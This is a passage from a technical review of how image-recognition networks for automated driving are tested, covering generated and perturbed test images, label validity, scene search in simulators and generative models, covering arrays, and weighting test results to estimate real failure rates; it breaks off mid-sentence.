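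A system-level test has the advantage of needing no metamorphic relation, because the simulator records whether the car left its lane. However, the test doesn't show whether the network was at fault. If a perturbation shifts the whole image to one side, the lane appears in the wrong place, and a network that steers correctly for what is in the image will drive off the road. This may explain why shifting was the most damaging perturbation in Udacity. A real car with a camera knocked out of position would have the same problem, but the remedy could be to check the camera's alignment rather than retrain the network.

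Training on perturbed images appeared to help in weather that the networks had not been trained on. The segmentation score in simulated rain rose from 0.39 to 0.65, and the share of successful drives in Udacity's own simulated snow rose from 35% to 78%. The share in normal conditions also rose, from 64% to 78%, on a set of test roads that included unfamiliar shapes. The extra training included new roads as well as perturbations. Lambertenghi and colleagues did not train a comparison network on the same roads without perturbations, so part of the improvement may come from having more data.

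### Do altered images keep their labels?

The fourth premise of the coverage argument requires test inputs to have correct labels. When a search alters a labelled image, testers usually assume that the original label still applies. Researchers have tested this assumption by showing the altered images to people.

Riccio and Tonella call an input valid if a human expert can confidently give it a label from the input domain. An image of a car is invalid for an animal classifier, even though the classifier will still label it as an animal. A digitally altered image of a dog may be valid even if it looks very unrealistic. A safety test needs a stricter requirement, because a recognisable image may never occur on a road. Riccio and Tonella similarly note that the pixel changes made by DeepXplore and DLFuzz would rarely occur outside a faulty camera.

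Their study covered five generators, three classification tasks and 220 human assessors. DeepXplore and DLFuzz change pixels, two other tools change the internal codes of generative models, and DeepJanus represents a handwritten digit as curves and moves their control points. Two automatic validators also judged the images. Both use a variational autoencoder trained on the same data as the network under test. The autoencoder reconstructs unfamiliar images badly, so the validators reject an image if its reconstruction is too poor.

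The validators accepted 84% of the generated images and agreed with the human assessors in 78% of cases. If both figures described the same images, the assessors would have accepted between 62% and 94% of them, so the validators' acceptance rate is a loose estimate of the human one. The validators had particular trouble with complex images, and with simple images that looked unlike the original dataset but people could still recognise.

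An image can also be valid and have the wrong label. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, distinguish three results: a valid image that keeps its label, a valid image that changes class, and an invalid image. For example, a generator may alter a handwritten 9 until people read it as a 4. If the network also classifies it as a 4, the test records an error even though the network is right. Riccio and Tonella found that all five generators could produce valid images but did not always preserve the label.

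Images whose correct label changed when they were altered are especially common among reported errors, because the search selects images on which the network's output changes. Suppose a generator makes 10,000 images and changes the correct label in 2% of them. The network gives the right new answer for all 200, but the test counts them as errors. Among the other 9,800 images, the network makes a real mistake on 1%, or 98. The test then reports 298 errors, of which two-thirds are false, even though 98% of the images kept their labels. Testers should therefore check the labels of the images that triggered an error, rather than a random sample of all generated images.

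Which generation method works better depends on the images. Maryam and colleagues, in a study with 364 human assessors, found that simple generative models were good enough for handwritten digits. For more complex photographs, diffusion models, which many current image generators use, produced up to 80% more valid images with the right label. Both studies used classifiers, which give each image one label. A street scene has a label for every object, and an alteration may keep the label of a nearby car correct while erasing a distant cyclist.

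Automatic filters and human checks can work together. *DiffGAN* (2024) describes a generator that looks for disagreements between networks. It filters its images with a structural similarity score and a network trained to tell real images from artificial ones, and three people then assessed the validity of the results. Human checks are also imperfect. *DiffGAN* notes that sorting images into many visually similar categories is slow and hard to do reliably without expert annotators. Judging whether a foggy image still shows a pedestrian is easier, but people may also disagree at the fog strengths where the detector begins to fail.

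### Why a count of errors is not a failure rate

DeepXplore found 1,969 disagreements from 2,000 seed images for VGG-16, a photograph classifier. On ordinary test images, VGG-16 had the correct answer among its five best guesses 92.6% of the time. DeepXplore repeatedly changed each seed image to cause a disagreement, so its count measures how easily a search can cause one, not how often VGG-16 errs on the images it receives.

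A failure rate is the number of errors divided by the number of images, with the images sampled as they will occur in use. A search looks for images that cause errors, so dividing the errors by the number of attempts gives only the success rate of the search, which a better algorithm would raise even if the network stayed the same.

Many of the errors may also have the same cause. *DeepXplore* warns that a tester can produce many errors by making tiny changes to one existing example. In DeepTest's results, 4,112 of the 6,339 errors, or 65%, came from one network in artificial fog. These fog errors may reflect a single weakness that one improvement to the network would remove.

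An error count can help compare two versions of a network if both run on the same altered images. If the tester runs a new search against each version, the counts also depend on the seeds and on how long each search ran. Even a fixed set favours the newer version if its developers trained it on those images, so some of the altered images should stay out of training.

A tester working with a single network usually learns more by grouping the errors by their apparent cause and looking for that cause in unaltered data. If artificial fog makes the detector miss people in light clothing, the tester can photograph such people in real fog. If the detector also misses them there, this confirms the fault, and a random sample of such photographs can show how often it occurs in those conditions.

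## Searching over scene attributes and generated images

Filters such as blur and artificial fog change how a photograph looks but don't move the people and objects in it. To find out whether a detector misses pedestrians who step out from behind a van, a tester has to change the scene itself or find images in which it differs. The tester can search three sources for such scenes. A collection of labelled images contains real scenes, but only those that someone has photographed. A simulator can build new scenes from the objects its developers have modelled. A generative model, trained on many images to produce similar ones, can show things that nobody modelled, but the tester then has to work out what each image shows.

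### Weak groups in labelled images

Testers can search labelled images for a group, defined by a few attribute values, on which the network does much worse than average. Researchers call such a group a slice. For the pedestrian detector, "dusk, dark clothing" is a slice that leaves weather, road and occlusion open. Each of the five attributes either takes one of its values or stays open, so there are 5 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 5 − 1 = 1,599 slices. A program can calculate every slice's miss rate from a table with one row per pedestrian. With many more attributes this takes too long, so the program starts with single values and adds a second value only to slices that already look weak.

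Small slices often look weak by chance. If the detector misses 5% of people overall, it will miss two or more in a slice of eight about 6% of the time, even when that slice is no harder than the rest, and the tester will see a miss rate of at least 25%. In a slice of 400 people, 60 misses are a rate of only 15%, but chance would almost never produce so many. Testing many slices also increases the number of false alarms. If the detector were equally good on all 1,599 slices, a test at the usual 5% significance level could still flag about 80 of them. The tester therefore needs a minimum slice size, a stricter significance threshold, and fresh images to confirm the result.

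The search also requires data on each person's attributes, which photographs seldom record. A simulator has this information because it placed the people in the scene. In *Semantic Concept Testing in Autonomous Driving by Extraction of Object-Level Annotations From CARLA*, Gannamaneni, Houben and Akila (2021) extracted details of each simulated pedestrian, such as age, gender and shirt colour, from the open-source driving simulator CARLA. They then compared a network's performance across groups defined by these attributes.

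The attribute that defines a weak slice may not be the cause of the detector's poor performance on it. If the people in dark clothing stand further from the camera, the slice "dark clothing" will look weak even if clothing has no effect on the detector. To separate the two, a tester working with photographs can only compare people at similar distances, while one using a simulator can render the same scene twice and change only the coat.

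Some methods search for weak groups without any recorded attributes. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) represents each image with a model trained on pictures and captions, looks for clusters where errors concentrate, and describes each cluster in words. In an evaluation with 1,235 known weak groups, it found 36%, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. It missed nearly two-thirds of the groups, so attributes are worth recording wherever possible. Such methods are most useful for suggesting attributes that nobody had thought to record.

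### Scenes as vectors in a simulator

To search in a simulator, the tester writes each scene as a vector, a list with one entry per attribute. An entry can be a choice, such as "fog", or a number, such as the pedestrian's distance in metres. The simulator turns the vector into an image and supplies the correct labels. The network processes the image, and an objective turns the network's output into a score, such as the network's confidence that there is a person where the simulator put one. The search then uses the scores to choose the next vectors.

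An evolutionary search keeps a population of scenes and combines the most promising ones. Suppose the detector finds a fully visible person in light clothing on an urban road in fog at dusk with a confidence of 0.60, and a partly hidden person in dark clothing on a rural road on a clear night with a confidence of 0.55. The program can cross the two scenes by taking the surroundings from the first and the occlusion and clothing from the second. The new scene has a partly hidden person in dark clothing on an urban road in fog at dusk. If the detector's confidence drops to 0.30, this scene has a good chance of becoming a parent in the next round. The program also mutates some scenes by replacing an entry at random, which introduces values that no parent had. It has to check every new scene against the ontology's rules, because crossing could easily produce fog at night, which the developers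 have excluded.

This takes many runs, and rendering a realistic scene is slow. An adaptive search needs fewer runs because it fits a statistical model to the results so far. For any untested scene, the model predicts the network's confidence and how uncertain that prediction is. The search picks a scene with low predicted confidence or high uncertainty, runs it, and updates the model. This works well with a handful of attributes but becomes difficult with dozens, because most of the space is far from any tested scene.

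In *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation* (2018), Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues generate images that a network gets wrong, add them to the training data and retrain the network. They record each failure in an error table, with columns for attributes such as the car model, the background and the brightness. They analyse the table to find values that recur, which the generator uses to produce more failures of the same kind. They tested the method on an object detector for driving and compared it with ordinary ways of enlarging a training set.

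An error table that contains only failures can mislead. If 80% of the failures show a dark car, but so do 80% of all generated scenes, the network fails no more often on scenes with a dark car than on scenes without one. The tester therefore has to compare the failures with the scenes that the network handled correctly.

### Search and combinatorial testing on the same scene model

A tester with a fixed number of simulator runs could use them for a search or for a covering array, which includes every pair or triple of attribute values. *An empirical comparison of combinatorial testing and search-based testing* (Klück, Li and colleagues, 2023) compares the two methods on two prototype emergency braking systems. Each prototype detects objects ahead and controls the brakes, so the study tests driving functions, and a crash does not show whether the detection or the braking was at fault.

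All the methods used the same ontology, which the team built from Euro NCAP's test scenarios and converted into a list of parameters and rules. A scene has the test car, one to three other vehicles and up to two pedestrians, each with a type, a position and speeds. The evolutionary search started with 40 scenes and ran for five generations. It favoured scenes with a short time to collision, which is the time until two objects would collide if they kept their course and speed. The team combined six such searches into one set of about 1,000 tests and did this ten times for each system. The covering array for pairs had 978 tests, as did each of ten random sets.

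The team distinguished five types of crash. One is hitting the vehicle ahead, and the other four are front and side collisions with each of the two pedestrians, classified by which side of the box around the pedestrian the car strikes. The table gives averages over the ten sets for search and random testing. The last row is for a covering array for triples, which has more than twenty times as many tests.

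| Method | Tests | Crashes, system 1 | Crash types, system 1 | Crashes, system 2 | Crash types, system 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary search | about 1,000 | 198 | 3.3 | 397 | 3.4 |
| Random | 978 | 39 | 2.8 | 34 | 3.1 |
| All pairs | 978 | 36 | 4 | 77 | 5 |
| All triples | 21,418 | 1,851 | 5 | 1,898 | 5 |

The search caused at least five times as many crashes as the other methods with a similar number of tests, but fewer types of crash than the covering array. For the first system, Klück and colleagues attribute the smaller variety to the pedestrians' positions. The pedestrian who crosses from the right may be hidden by parked cars and is easy to hit, so the search concentrates on such scenes and rarely produces a crash with the other pedestrian. On the second system, none of the more than 9,400 search tests caused a frontal collision with the pedestrian from the left.

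The search also covered the scene model less evenly, because it kept returning to similar scenes. It reached about 75% of the pairs and 30% of the triples, while random testing reached 80% and 34%, and the array of pairs reached 100% and 42%.

The covering array's advantage in crash types is less certain than the table suggests, because the team ran only one array for pairs. On the second system, only one of the array's 978 tests produced the fifth crash type, and another array might have missed it. On the first system, the array found no collisions with the vehicle ahead. These were rare, and even the array for triples produced only two. The search produced five across all ten sets, in fewer than half as many tests. A crash type also records only what the car hit, so crashes of the same type could have different causes.

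The scene model contains only moving objects, so it can't be used to test how either method handles fog or dark clothing. But searches for perception errors should also tend to keep returning to the easiest failure. One remedy is to start a separate, short search from each row of a covering array. This spreads the searches over the domain, and each one looks for a failure near its starting point.

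### Searching the codes of a generative model

A search through a generative model starts with a latent code $z$, generates the image $G(z)$, runs the network $f$ on it, scores the output, and uses the score to choose a new code. The goal is to find a $z$ for which $f(G(z))$ is wrong. A small change to the code can alter a face's expression or a car's shape, which no simple image filter can do. Many earlier methods work this way. Mimicry, for example, mixes the code of one image with that of an image from another class and uses an evolutionary algorithm to find the mixture at which the network's prediction changes.

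Three methods take different approaches. *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (Duan, Dwyer and Yang, 2026) presents LATTE, *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (Chen, Weissl and Stocco, 2026) presents Detect, and *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weissl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026) presents HyNeA.

| | LATTE | Detect | HyNeA |
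|---|---|---|---|
| What it changes | The code of a real image | One feature of a generated image | The weights of a network that steers the generator |
| What guides the change | The direction of an image from another class | How sensitive the tested network is to the feature | The tested network's output and the size of the change |
| Access to the tested network | Outputs only | Gradients, or outputs in a slower version | Gradients |
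| Generator | Autoencoder | StyleGAN | Diffusion model |
| What counts as a failure | A changed prediction | A large drop in confidence, or a changed prediction | A changed prediction |

LATTE has no feedback loop. It encodes a correctly classified image, picks an image of another class as an "anchor", and moves the code part of the way towards it:

$$z_{\text{new}} = z_{\text{seed}} + \frac{E}{10}\,(z_{\text{anchor}} - z_{\text{seed}})$$

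The tester sets $E$, normally to 3, which places the new code 30% of the way to the anchor. The program then replaces each part of the code with the nearest entry in a learned list and decodes the result. This replacement keeps the image close to those the autoencoder can generate well. Since no step depends on an earlier output, the network can process thousands of images in batches.

Detect uses StyleGAN, an image generator whose code has thousands of separate channels, many of which control a recognisable feature such as eyebrow shape or lighting. Detect calculates how strongly each channel affects the tested network's output, then changes the most influential channels one at a time. If a change lowers the score for the right answer by more than 40%, a vision-language model compares the images before and after and judges whether the change is relevant to the task. If the task is detecting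 glasses, for example, removing them should lower the score, but raising the eyebrows should not. For the relevant channels, Detect then searches for the smallest change that alters the network's answer.

HyNeA uses a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps until an image appears. Weissl and colleagues leave this model as it is and attach a copy of some of its parts, which can steer the generation. The copy has no influence at the start, so the first image is an ordinary one. For each test case, the program then adjusts the copy's weights to reduce

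$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert X - X_0 \rVert_F + \text{CE}(f(X), t)$$

where $X_0$ is the first image and $X$ the current one. The first term measures how much the pixels have changed. The second, the cross-entropy, is small when the network is confident of the wrong answer $t$ that the tester has chosen. The program calculates the gradient through the tested network and back through all the denoising steps, which uses a lot of memory but needs few rounds. For photographs of everyday objects, 17 to 25 rounds were enough on average.

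The method needs a diffusion model trained on relevant images, but Weissl and colleagues call it dataset-free because it needs no examples of failures. For driving, they used a diffusion model trained on real road scenes and a control network that fixes the street layout.

### What these searches found

Detect gives the most information about why a network fails. Chen and colleagues applied it to two networks that classify whether a person in a portrait wears glasses. The networks had nearly the same accuracy on test images, 99.7% for ResNet50 and 99.2% for a vision transformer called SWAG. But among the images where changing one feature strongly lowered a network's score, that feature was related to the glasses in 329 of 415 images (79%) for ResNet50 and only 55 of 168 (33%) for SWAG. The irrelevant features that affected the scores included face width and lighting for SWAG, and eyebrow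 height and clothing for ResNet50.

Chen and colleagues summarise this as a relevance ratio of 0.65 for ResNet50 and 0.41 for SWAG, calculated from channels instead of images. Their counts of relevant and irrelevant channels add up to more than the number of channels, presumably because some channels affected the glasses on some faces and something else on others. If each channel counts once, 72% of ResNet50's channels and 65% of SWAG's were relevant on at least some faces. The networks rank the same on every count, but the difference between them depends heavily on the counting method. A lower score is not necessarily an error, because the network may still give the right answer.

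Detect was much faster than Mimicry (about 1.3 seconds per test on the glasses task, compared with 97) and changed the images less. For a car detector, however, Mimicry came closer to the point at which the network's output changes. Chen and colleagues think a robust detector may respond only to changes larger than a change in a single feature.

LATTE reported 9% to 29% more failures than Mimicry with the same number of tests, on six networks that classify digits or photographs. It counts a failure whenever the network's prediction for the new image differs from its prediction for the original, even if the new prediction is correct because the new image shows something else. Duan and colleagues accept that a changed prediction is not always an error. They used a separate vision network to measure how much the new images differed from the originals, and LATTE's differed less than those of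 the other methods. This makes it less likely that the images' correct labels changed, but it doesn't show how many stayed the same.

One of their own results, from an additional search for images on which two networks disagree, suggests that many images may have become ambiguous. The two house-number networks each make errors on about 4% of ordinary test images, so they can disagree on at most about 8% of them, because at least one must be wrong whenever they differ. They disagreed on 50% of LATTE's images. The search may be very good at finding weak points, or it may produce many digits that have no clear reading, and only people looking at the images could settle this. The failure counts are also inconsistent. For one digit classifier at the normal setting, the paper gives 2,875 in one place and more than 4,300 in another.

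HyNeA's introduction claims that the method finds 20% to 100% more relevant failure-inducing cases than earlier methods at comparable runtime. The paper compares it with Mimicry and with GIFTbench, the diffusion-based generator of Maryam and colleagues, which adds noise to codes and recombines them. Each method produced ten cases for each class or facial attribute, running the tested network at most about 2,700 times per case. The table shows how often the prediction changed or, for driving scenes, the share of the detector's five most confident detections that changed.

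| Task | HyNeA | Mimicry | GIFTbench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs, three classifiers | 100% | 82–95% | 100% |
| Attributes of faces | 100% | 1% | 47% |
| Driving scenes | 100% | no suitable generator | 72% |

On photographs, HyNeA's rate is the same as GIFTbench's and 5% to 22% higher than Mimicry's. Compared with GIFTbench, it is 39% higher on driving scenes and 113% higher on faces. The range in the introduction therefore fits only some of these comparisons. "Relevant" might instead mean that the network gave the particular wrong answer the search targeted. On photographs, HyNeA always achieved this, four to six times as often as GIFTbench (16% to 25% of cases), but the comparison is hardly fair because GIFTbench does not target a particular answer.

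HyNeA also had the advantage of using gradients, which the other two methods don't. This explains why it needed so few runs of the tested network, but a tester who cannot see inside the network can't compute those gradients. HyNeA was faster than both methods on photographs, but on faces it took 221 seconds per case, compared with 52 for Mimicry.

Human judgements support HyNeA more clearly than the failure counts do. Twenty people viewed a sample of the photographs and judged that 79% of HyNeA's images still showed the original object, compared with 46% for GIFTbench and 29% for Mimicry. If only images that keep their label count as failures, HyNeA produces about 79 real failures per 100 cases, GIFTbench about 46 and Mimicry about 24 to 27. These figures are rough because the raters agreed only moderately and saw only four images from GIFTbench.

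Nobody rated the driving scenes in this way, although label changes are a particular danger there, because an easy way to stop a detector from finding a pedestrian is to remove the pedestrian from the image. HyNeA penalises changed pixels, so erasing a person close to the car incurs a large penalty, but a person 60 metres away occupies so few pixels that erasing them adds almost nothing to it. Weissl and colleagues show examples in which the street stays coherent, but it would look just as coherent without the pedestrian, so a tester has to check that the person is still there.

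### Combining attributes in words

The codes of a generative model don't correspond to the attributes in an ontology, so a search through them gives no semantic coverage. Models that generate images from text can connect the two. Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023) use such a model in PromptAttack, the method they present in *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*. They describe the operating domain by attributes, write a combination of attribute values as a text prompt, and generate many images from it. The classifier's accuracy on these images shows how well it handles the subgroup with those values.

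Metzen and colleagues select the subgroups by combinatorial testing. For the pedestrian detector, a covering array for pairs needs 16 prompts, such as "a pedestrian in dark clothing, partly hidden, on an urban road at night in snow". With 50 images each, this takes 800 images instead of the 21,600 needed for all 432 classes. The 50 images also avoid a weakness of minimal covering arrays, in which one lucky pass can hide a high failure rate. In a controlled experiment, Metzen and colleagues found that PromptAttack identified systematic errors with high accuracy. They then used it to find previously unknown errors in classifiers of everyday photographs. (CIT4DNN combines values of latent codes instead of words.)

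The images may not cover every pair even though the prompts do. An image generator that tends to draw pedestrians in full view may do so in all 50 images for "partly hidden". The tester would then have a good result for partly hidden pedestrians without a single image of one. Tagging a few images from each prompt by hand would reveal this.

*RBT4DNN* (Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues, 2025) starts from requirements that each state a condition and a consequence in semantic terms, for example "if a pedestrian is crossing directly ahead, the network shall not tell the car to accelerate". The condition becomes the prompt for the image generator, and the consequence becomes the oracle. The tester doesn't need to label each image, because the same consequence applies to every image that meets the condition. Mozumder and colleagues report that, in experiments with handwritten digits, faces, everyday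 photographs and driving scenes, the generated images were realistic and varied, matched the conditions and revealed faults.

This also restores a link between tests and written requirements that perception testing usually lacks. It works only for requirements whose conditions an image generator can depict. Weissl and colleagues object that prompts give limited control and don't guarantee that an image has the intended properties. That would be a serious problem for RBT4DNN, because if an image lacked a pedestrian that the requirement assumes, a correct network would appear to break the requirement.

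A requirement usually leaves most scene attributes unspecified, so the images generated to test it may all show the weather and clothing that the generator produces most often. A tester could combine the two methods by taking the condition from the requirement, filling in the unspecified attributes from a covering array, and generating several images for each combination.

### From generated images to real ones

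A failure on a generated image matters if the network would also fail on a similar image from a real camera. It might not, because a simulator may draw skin or wet asphalt too smoothly, or a generative model may leave faint patterns that people don't notice but a network reacts to. These patterns are a particular concern in searches guided by gradients, which can produce exactly the pattern that disturbs the tested network. High realism ratings from people do not rule out such patterns, since people also fail to notice adversarial noise.

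The gap can hide failures too. A generator that saw few wheelchair users in training will seldom draw one, and a search through its codes is unlikely to find that the detector misses them. Settings that make images more realistic can make this worse. Many StyleGAN-based tools use truncation, which moves each code $w$ towards the average code $\bar w$:

$$w' = \bar w + \psi\,(w - \bar w)$$

With $\psi = 1$ the code is unchanged, and smaller values make the image more typical. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, measured the effect on tests generated with a method based on Mimicry. For handwritten digits, people accepted 11 of 25 images as valid without truncation and 20 of 25 with $\psi = 0.6$, but the average visual difference between the accepted images fell by about a fifth. For small colour photographs, the number of valid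 images rose from 13 to 17 and the difference fell by about a tenth.

These figures are imprecise because each setting had only 25 images. Stronger truncation did not always help, and at $\psi = 0.5$ the number of valid digits fell to 17. Merabishvili and colleagues recommend moderate truncation as a compromise, but even that makes corner cases harder to find, because unusual images come from codes far from the average. Detect's experiments used $\psi = 0.7$ for faces and dogs and $\psi = 0.5$ for cars, so they probably explored fairly typical examples of each.

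Chen and colleagues retrained the last layer of ResNet50 on a mixture of real portraits and images from Detect. Its accuracy on new images from the same generator rose from 93.5% to 100%, while its accuracy on real test portraits stayed at 99.7%. The retraining did no measurable harm, but there is no evidence that it improved the network on real faces. The network made so few errors on the real test set that an improvement would have been hard to detect. Real portraits with unusual eyebrows or lighting would have been a better test.

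Klück and colleagues likewise did not check their simulated crashes against reality. Such a check is expensive, but it need not cover every failure. Suppose a tester picks 30 scenes in which the detector missed a simulated pedestrian and restages them on a closed road with a dummy. If the detector misses the dummy in 12 of them, 40% of the simulated failures recur on the road, with a 95% confidence interval from about 23% to 59%. The tester should also restage 30 scenes in which the detector found the simulated pedestrian. If it misses the dummy in 12 of those as well, the simulation did not help to predict where the detector fails, even though 12 of the simulated failures recurred on the road.

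## What a covered test set shows about failure in operation

A test set with full semantic coverage contains every kind of input the ontology lists, but the proportions may differ greatly from those the network will meet in use. Wiesbrock illustrates the problem with a classifier that tells dogs from cats. It recognises 85% of dogs and 95% of cats, and its maker has promised a German customer 90% accuracy. The customer hires two testers, who each collect 1,000 images.

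| Test set | Dogs | Cats | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tester | 100 | 900 | 94% |
| Second tester | 900 | 100 | 86% |
| In proportion to the animals in Germany | 429 | 571 | 90.7% |

The first tester would accept the classifier and the second would reject it, although both test sets cover both classes. Germany has about three dogs for every four cats, and neither test set has these proportions, so neither is representative. Both testers could still have reached the right figure by weighting the accuracy for each class by its share of the population: 3/7 × 85% + 4/7 × 95% = 90.7%.

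The correct weights depend on where the classifier will be used. Wiesbrock uses the number of animals in the country, but people walk their dogs, so a street camera may well photograph three dogs for every cat. In that case the accuracy is 87.5%, which is less than the maker promised.

Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, states the same idea as a condition for acceptable safety:

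$$\frac{\sum_{i:\,A(i)\,\wedge\,G(i)} P(i)}{\sum_{i:\,A(i)} P(i)} \ge AC$$

Here $P(i)$ is the probability of meeting input $i$ in operation. $A(i)$ means the input satisfies the assumptions about the operating domain, and $G(i)$ means the network's output meets the safety requirement. $AC$ is the smallest acceptable share of outputs that meet this requirement. Burton points out that nobody can know $P$ completely for a system as complex as automated driving, so every measured failure rate is an approximation. A tester who divides the number of failures by the number of tests treats all inputs as equally likely.

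### Two experiments on selecting tests

Wiesbrock and Großmann tried different ways of selecting test images for the CenterNet detector from COCO, a large collection of labelled everyday photographs. They wrote a small ontology with four main entries (person, vehicle, outdoor and accessory) and selected images that covered all pairs, all triples or all combinations of four. They repeated the selection several times and compared the results with those for random selections of the same size.

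The combinatorial sets spread the images almost evenly over the ontology. The stricter the criterion, the less the selected images resembled the original collection. Wiesbrock and Großmann conclude that such tests will never reproduce the quality figures a developer reports.

The experiment supports the conclusion that the plain pass rate on a covering array is not an estimate of accuracy. But "never" is too strong, because the figures would agree if the network did equally well in every class or if the tester weighted the results.

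Their second experiment used PETA, a dataset of pedestrian images labelled with attributes. They trained a network to recognise the attributes, then selected test images in five ways. The developer's accuracy was about 95.5%.

| How the tester selects images | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|
| At random from the dataset | The reference, about 95.5% |
| Evenly over the attribute values | Significantly different |
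| By the frequency of each attribute value in the dataset | Much closer |
| By estimated frequencies of each value | About as close |
| By estimated frequencies and dependencies between attributes | Closer still |

The team estimated the frequencies from web statistics and its own experience, so rough knowledge of them was enough to improve the measurement. In *On a Systematic Test of ML-Based Systems*, Grube, Massah and colleagues (2024) conclude that, in general, accuracy depends strongly on the statistics of the test set as well as on the network.

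However, the team selected all the test images from the training data, so the experiment shows only that sampling by frequency can reproduce a figure measured on that data. The figure may not hold for pedestrians on a street, where the proportions may differ from those in PETA and the network was not trained on the images.

### Adding frequencies to an ontology

An ontology can show that a dataset has no images of some class, but not how common the class should be. *Probabilistically Extended Ontologies* (Wiesbrock and Großmann, 2024) therefore proposes attaching a probability to every class, which produces a probabilistically extended ontology, or PEON. For example, if three in seven animals are dogs and a third of dogs are black, the class "dog, black" has probability 3/7 × 1/3 = 1/7.

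For the pedestrian detector, this would take 396 probabilities, and few people could estimate how often "snow, dusk, rural road, partly hidden, reflective clothing" occurs. Wiesbrock starts instead with marginal frequencies, which describe one attribute at a time, such as how often it rains. The detector's five attributes have 17 values in total, and since the frequencies for each attribute add up to 100%, the developers need to supply only 12 numbers.

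Next they describe the dependencies. Some are logical, such as the rule that excludes fog at night, while others are tendencies. Suppose 20% of the pedestrians the car meets are out at night and 5% of all pedestrians wear reflective clothing. If the two were independent, 1% would be out at night in reflective clothing. But people are more likely to wear it in the dark. If 15% of those out at night wear it, they make up 3% of all pedestrians. That leaves 2% who wear it at other times, or 2.5% of the 80% who are out then.

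In this small example, the marginal frequencies and one further number determine all the others. Larger models leave more numbers undetermined, and Wiesbrock uses algorithms to find a joint distribution that has the given marginals and the described dependencies. The result is a Bayesian network, a graph in which the probabilities at each node depend on the values chosen at earlier nodes. Experts could write the network by hand, but they would have to revise many of its tables whenever they added or merged values. With Wiesbrock's method, they change the description and the program recalculates the tables.

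The program produces a test by drawing a class according to its probability and then drawing exact values, such as a distance, from the ranges that define the class. In a German railway research project, Wiesbrock and Großmann's team pass these descriptions to a 3D simulation, which renders the image and supplies the correct labels.

The overall failure rate is a sum over the classes:

$$p = \sum_{P} \varphi_P\, p_P$$

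where $\varphi_P$ is the probability that an input in operation belongs to class $P$, and $p_P$ is the failure rate in that class. The sum also gives a more informative measure of missing coverage than a count of empty classes. Suppose the tested classes account for 98% of all encounters with pedestrians and contribute 0.9 percentage points to the failure rate. The overall rate is then between 0.9%, if the network never fails in the untested classes, and 2.9%, if it always does. Six empty classes out of 396 could make up 10% of the encounters or almost none of them.

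A company can also use the sum to reinterpret past tests. Wiesbrock assigns each test to its class and weights it by the class's probability in operation divided by its share of the test set. In the first tester's set, each dog counts 4.29 times and each cat 0.63 times. This corrects the average only if every class has been tested, and it increases the random error because the result depends heavily on only 100 dogs. The standard error, the typical size of the random error, is about 1.6 percentage points, compared with 0.9 for a set with the right proportions.

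Weighting relies on the statistical form of the uniformity hypothesis within each class. If the test images of people in dark clothing all show them against white walls, weighting the class correctly won't make those images representative of such people in front of hedges.

The frequencies may also be wrong. If the network misses 20% of the people in some group, and the group makes up 3% of encounters instead of the assumed 1%, it adds 0.6 percentage points to the overall miss rate instead of 0.2. A PEON helps here because a reviewer can find the assumed 1% in the model and compare it with traffic counts.

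### Giving rare groups more tests

Sampling in proportion to frequency produces few tests of rare situations, some of which are the most dangerous. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) describes risk as exposure times severity, where exposure is how often a situation occurs. A rare situation with severe consequences can therefore carry as much risk as a common one with mild consequences.

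Stratified sampling solves much of this problem. The tester divides the population into groups, called strata, decides how many tests to run in each, and weights each group's results by how common the group is in operation. Running more tests in a group then gives a more precise estimate of its failure rate without increasing the group's weight in the total.

Suppose wheelchair users make up 1% of the pedestrians a car meets. The detector misses 20% of them and 1% of everyone else, so its overall miss rate is 1.19%. The table shows three ways of dividing 2,000 tests and the resulting standard errors in percentage points.

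| Wheelchair users | Other pedestrians | Error in overall miss rate | Error in wheelchair users' miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,980 | 0.24 | 8.9 |
| 400 | 1,600 | 0.25 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.31 | 1.3 |

Increasing the number of wheelchair users from 20 to 400 hardly affects the precision of the overall figure, but it makes the figure for wheelchair users more than four times as precise. The tester must then apply the weights when calculating the overall figure. With 400 wheelchair users, the tester would expect 96 misses in 2,000 tests, and dividing 96 by 2,000 without weighting gives 4.8%, four times the true rate.

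If the only aim is a precise overall rate, the best division is known as Neyman allocation:

$$n_P \propto \varphi_P \sqrt{p_P(1-p_P)}$$

In the example, this method assigns 78 tests to wheelchair users. Wiesbrock and Großmann recommend it, but their formula omits the square root and would assign 281. The omission raises the error in the overall rate only slightly here, from 0.23 to 0.24 points.

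The tester needs rough failure rates before using either formula, so Wiesbrock and Großmann begin with a random selection of tests. If a class has no failures in $n$ tests, they estimate its failure rate as $1/(n+1)$. A class that passes all 20 of its tests therefore has an estimated failure rate of about 4.8% and continues to receive tests.

Neyman allocation does not account for harm, so a safety team may want far more tests of wheelchair users than it allocates. The team may also want a separate limit for each group. In 2024, Wiesbrock and Großmann proposed sampling all skin colours equally often to make test results independent of skin colour. Equal sampling is not enough, because the average can still hide a high miss rate in one group, as in Wiesbrock's later railway example.

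### How many tests are enough?

Suppose a tester wants to show that a detector misses less than 1% of the people in one class. If the true miss rate were 1%, the detector would pass $n$ independent tests in a row with probability $0.99^n$. This falls below 5% at $n = 299$, so 299 tests without a failure show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. If the tester allows one failure, the tester needs 473 tests.

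Doing this for all 396 classes takes 396 × 299 = 118,404 failure-free tests, and the 95% confidence still applies to each class separately. If the detector missed exactly 1% of people in every class, about 20 classes would pass by luck. To keep the chance of any such pass at 5% or less, the tester needs 894 tests per class, or 354,024 in total.

Good detectors would also have trouble with this requirement. One that misses only 0.1% of people in every class is ten times better than it needs to be, but it would have at least one failure in about 102 of the 396 classes. A fairer test allows some failures and limits both kinds of mistake: rejecting a good network and accepting a bad one. For this, Wiesbrock gives the formula

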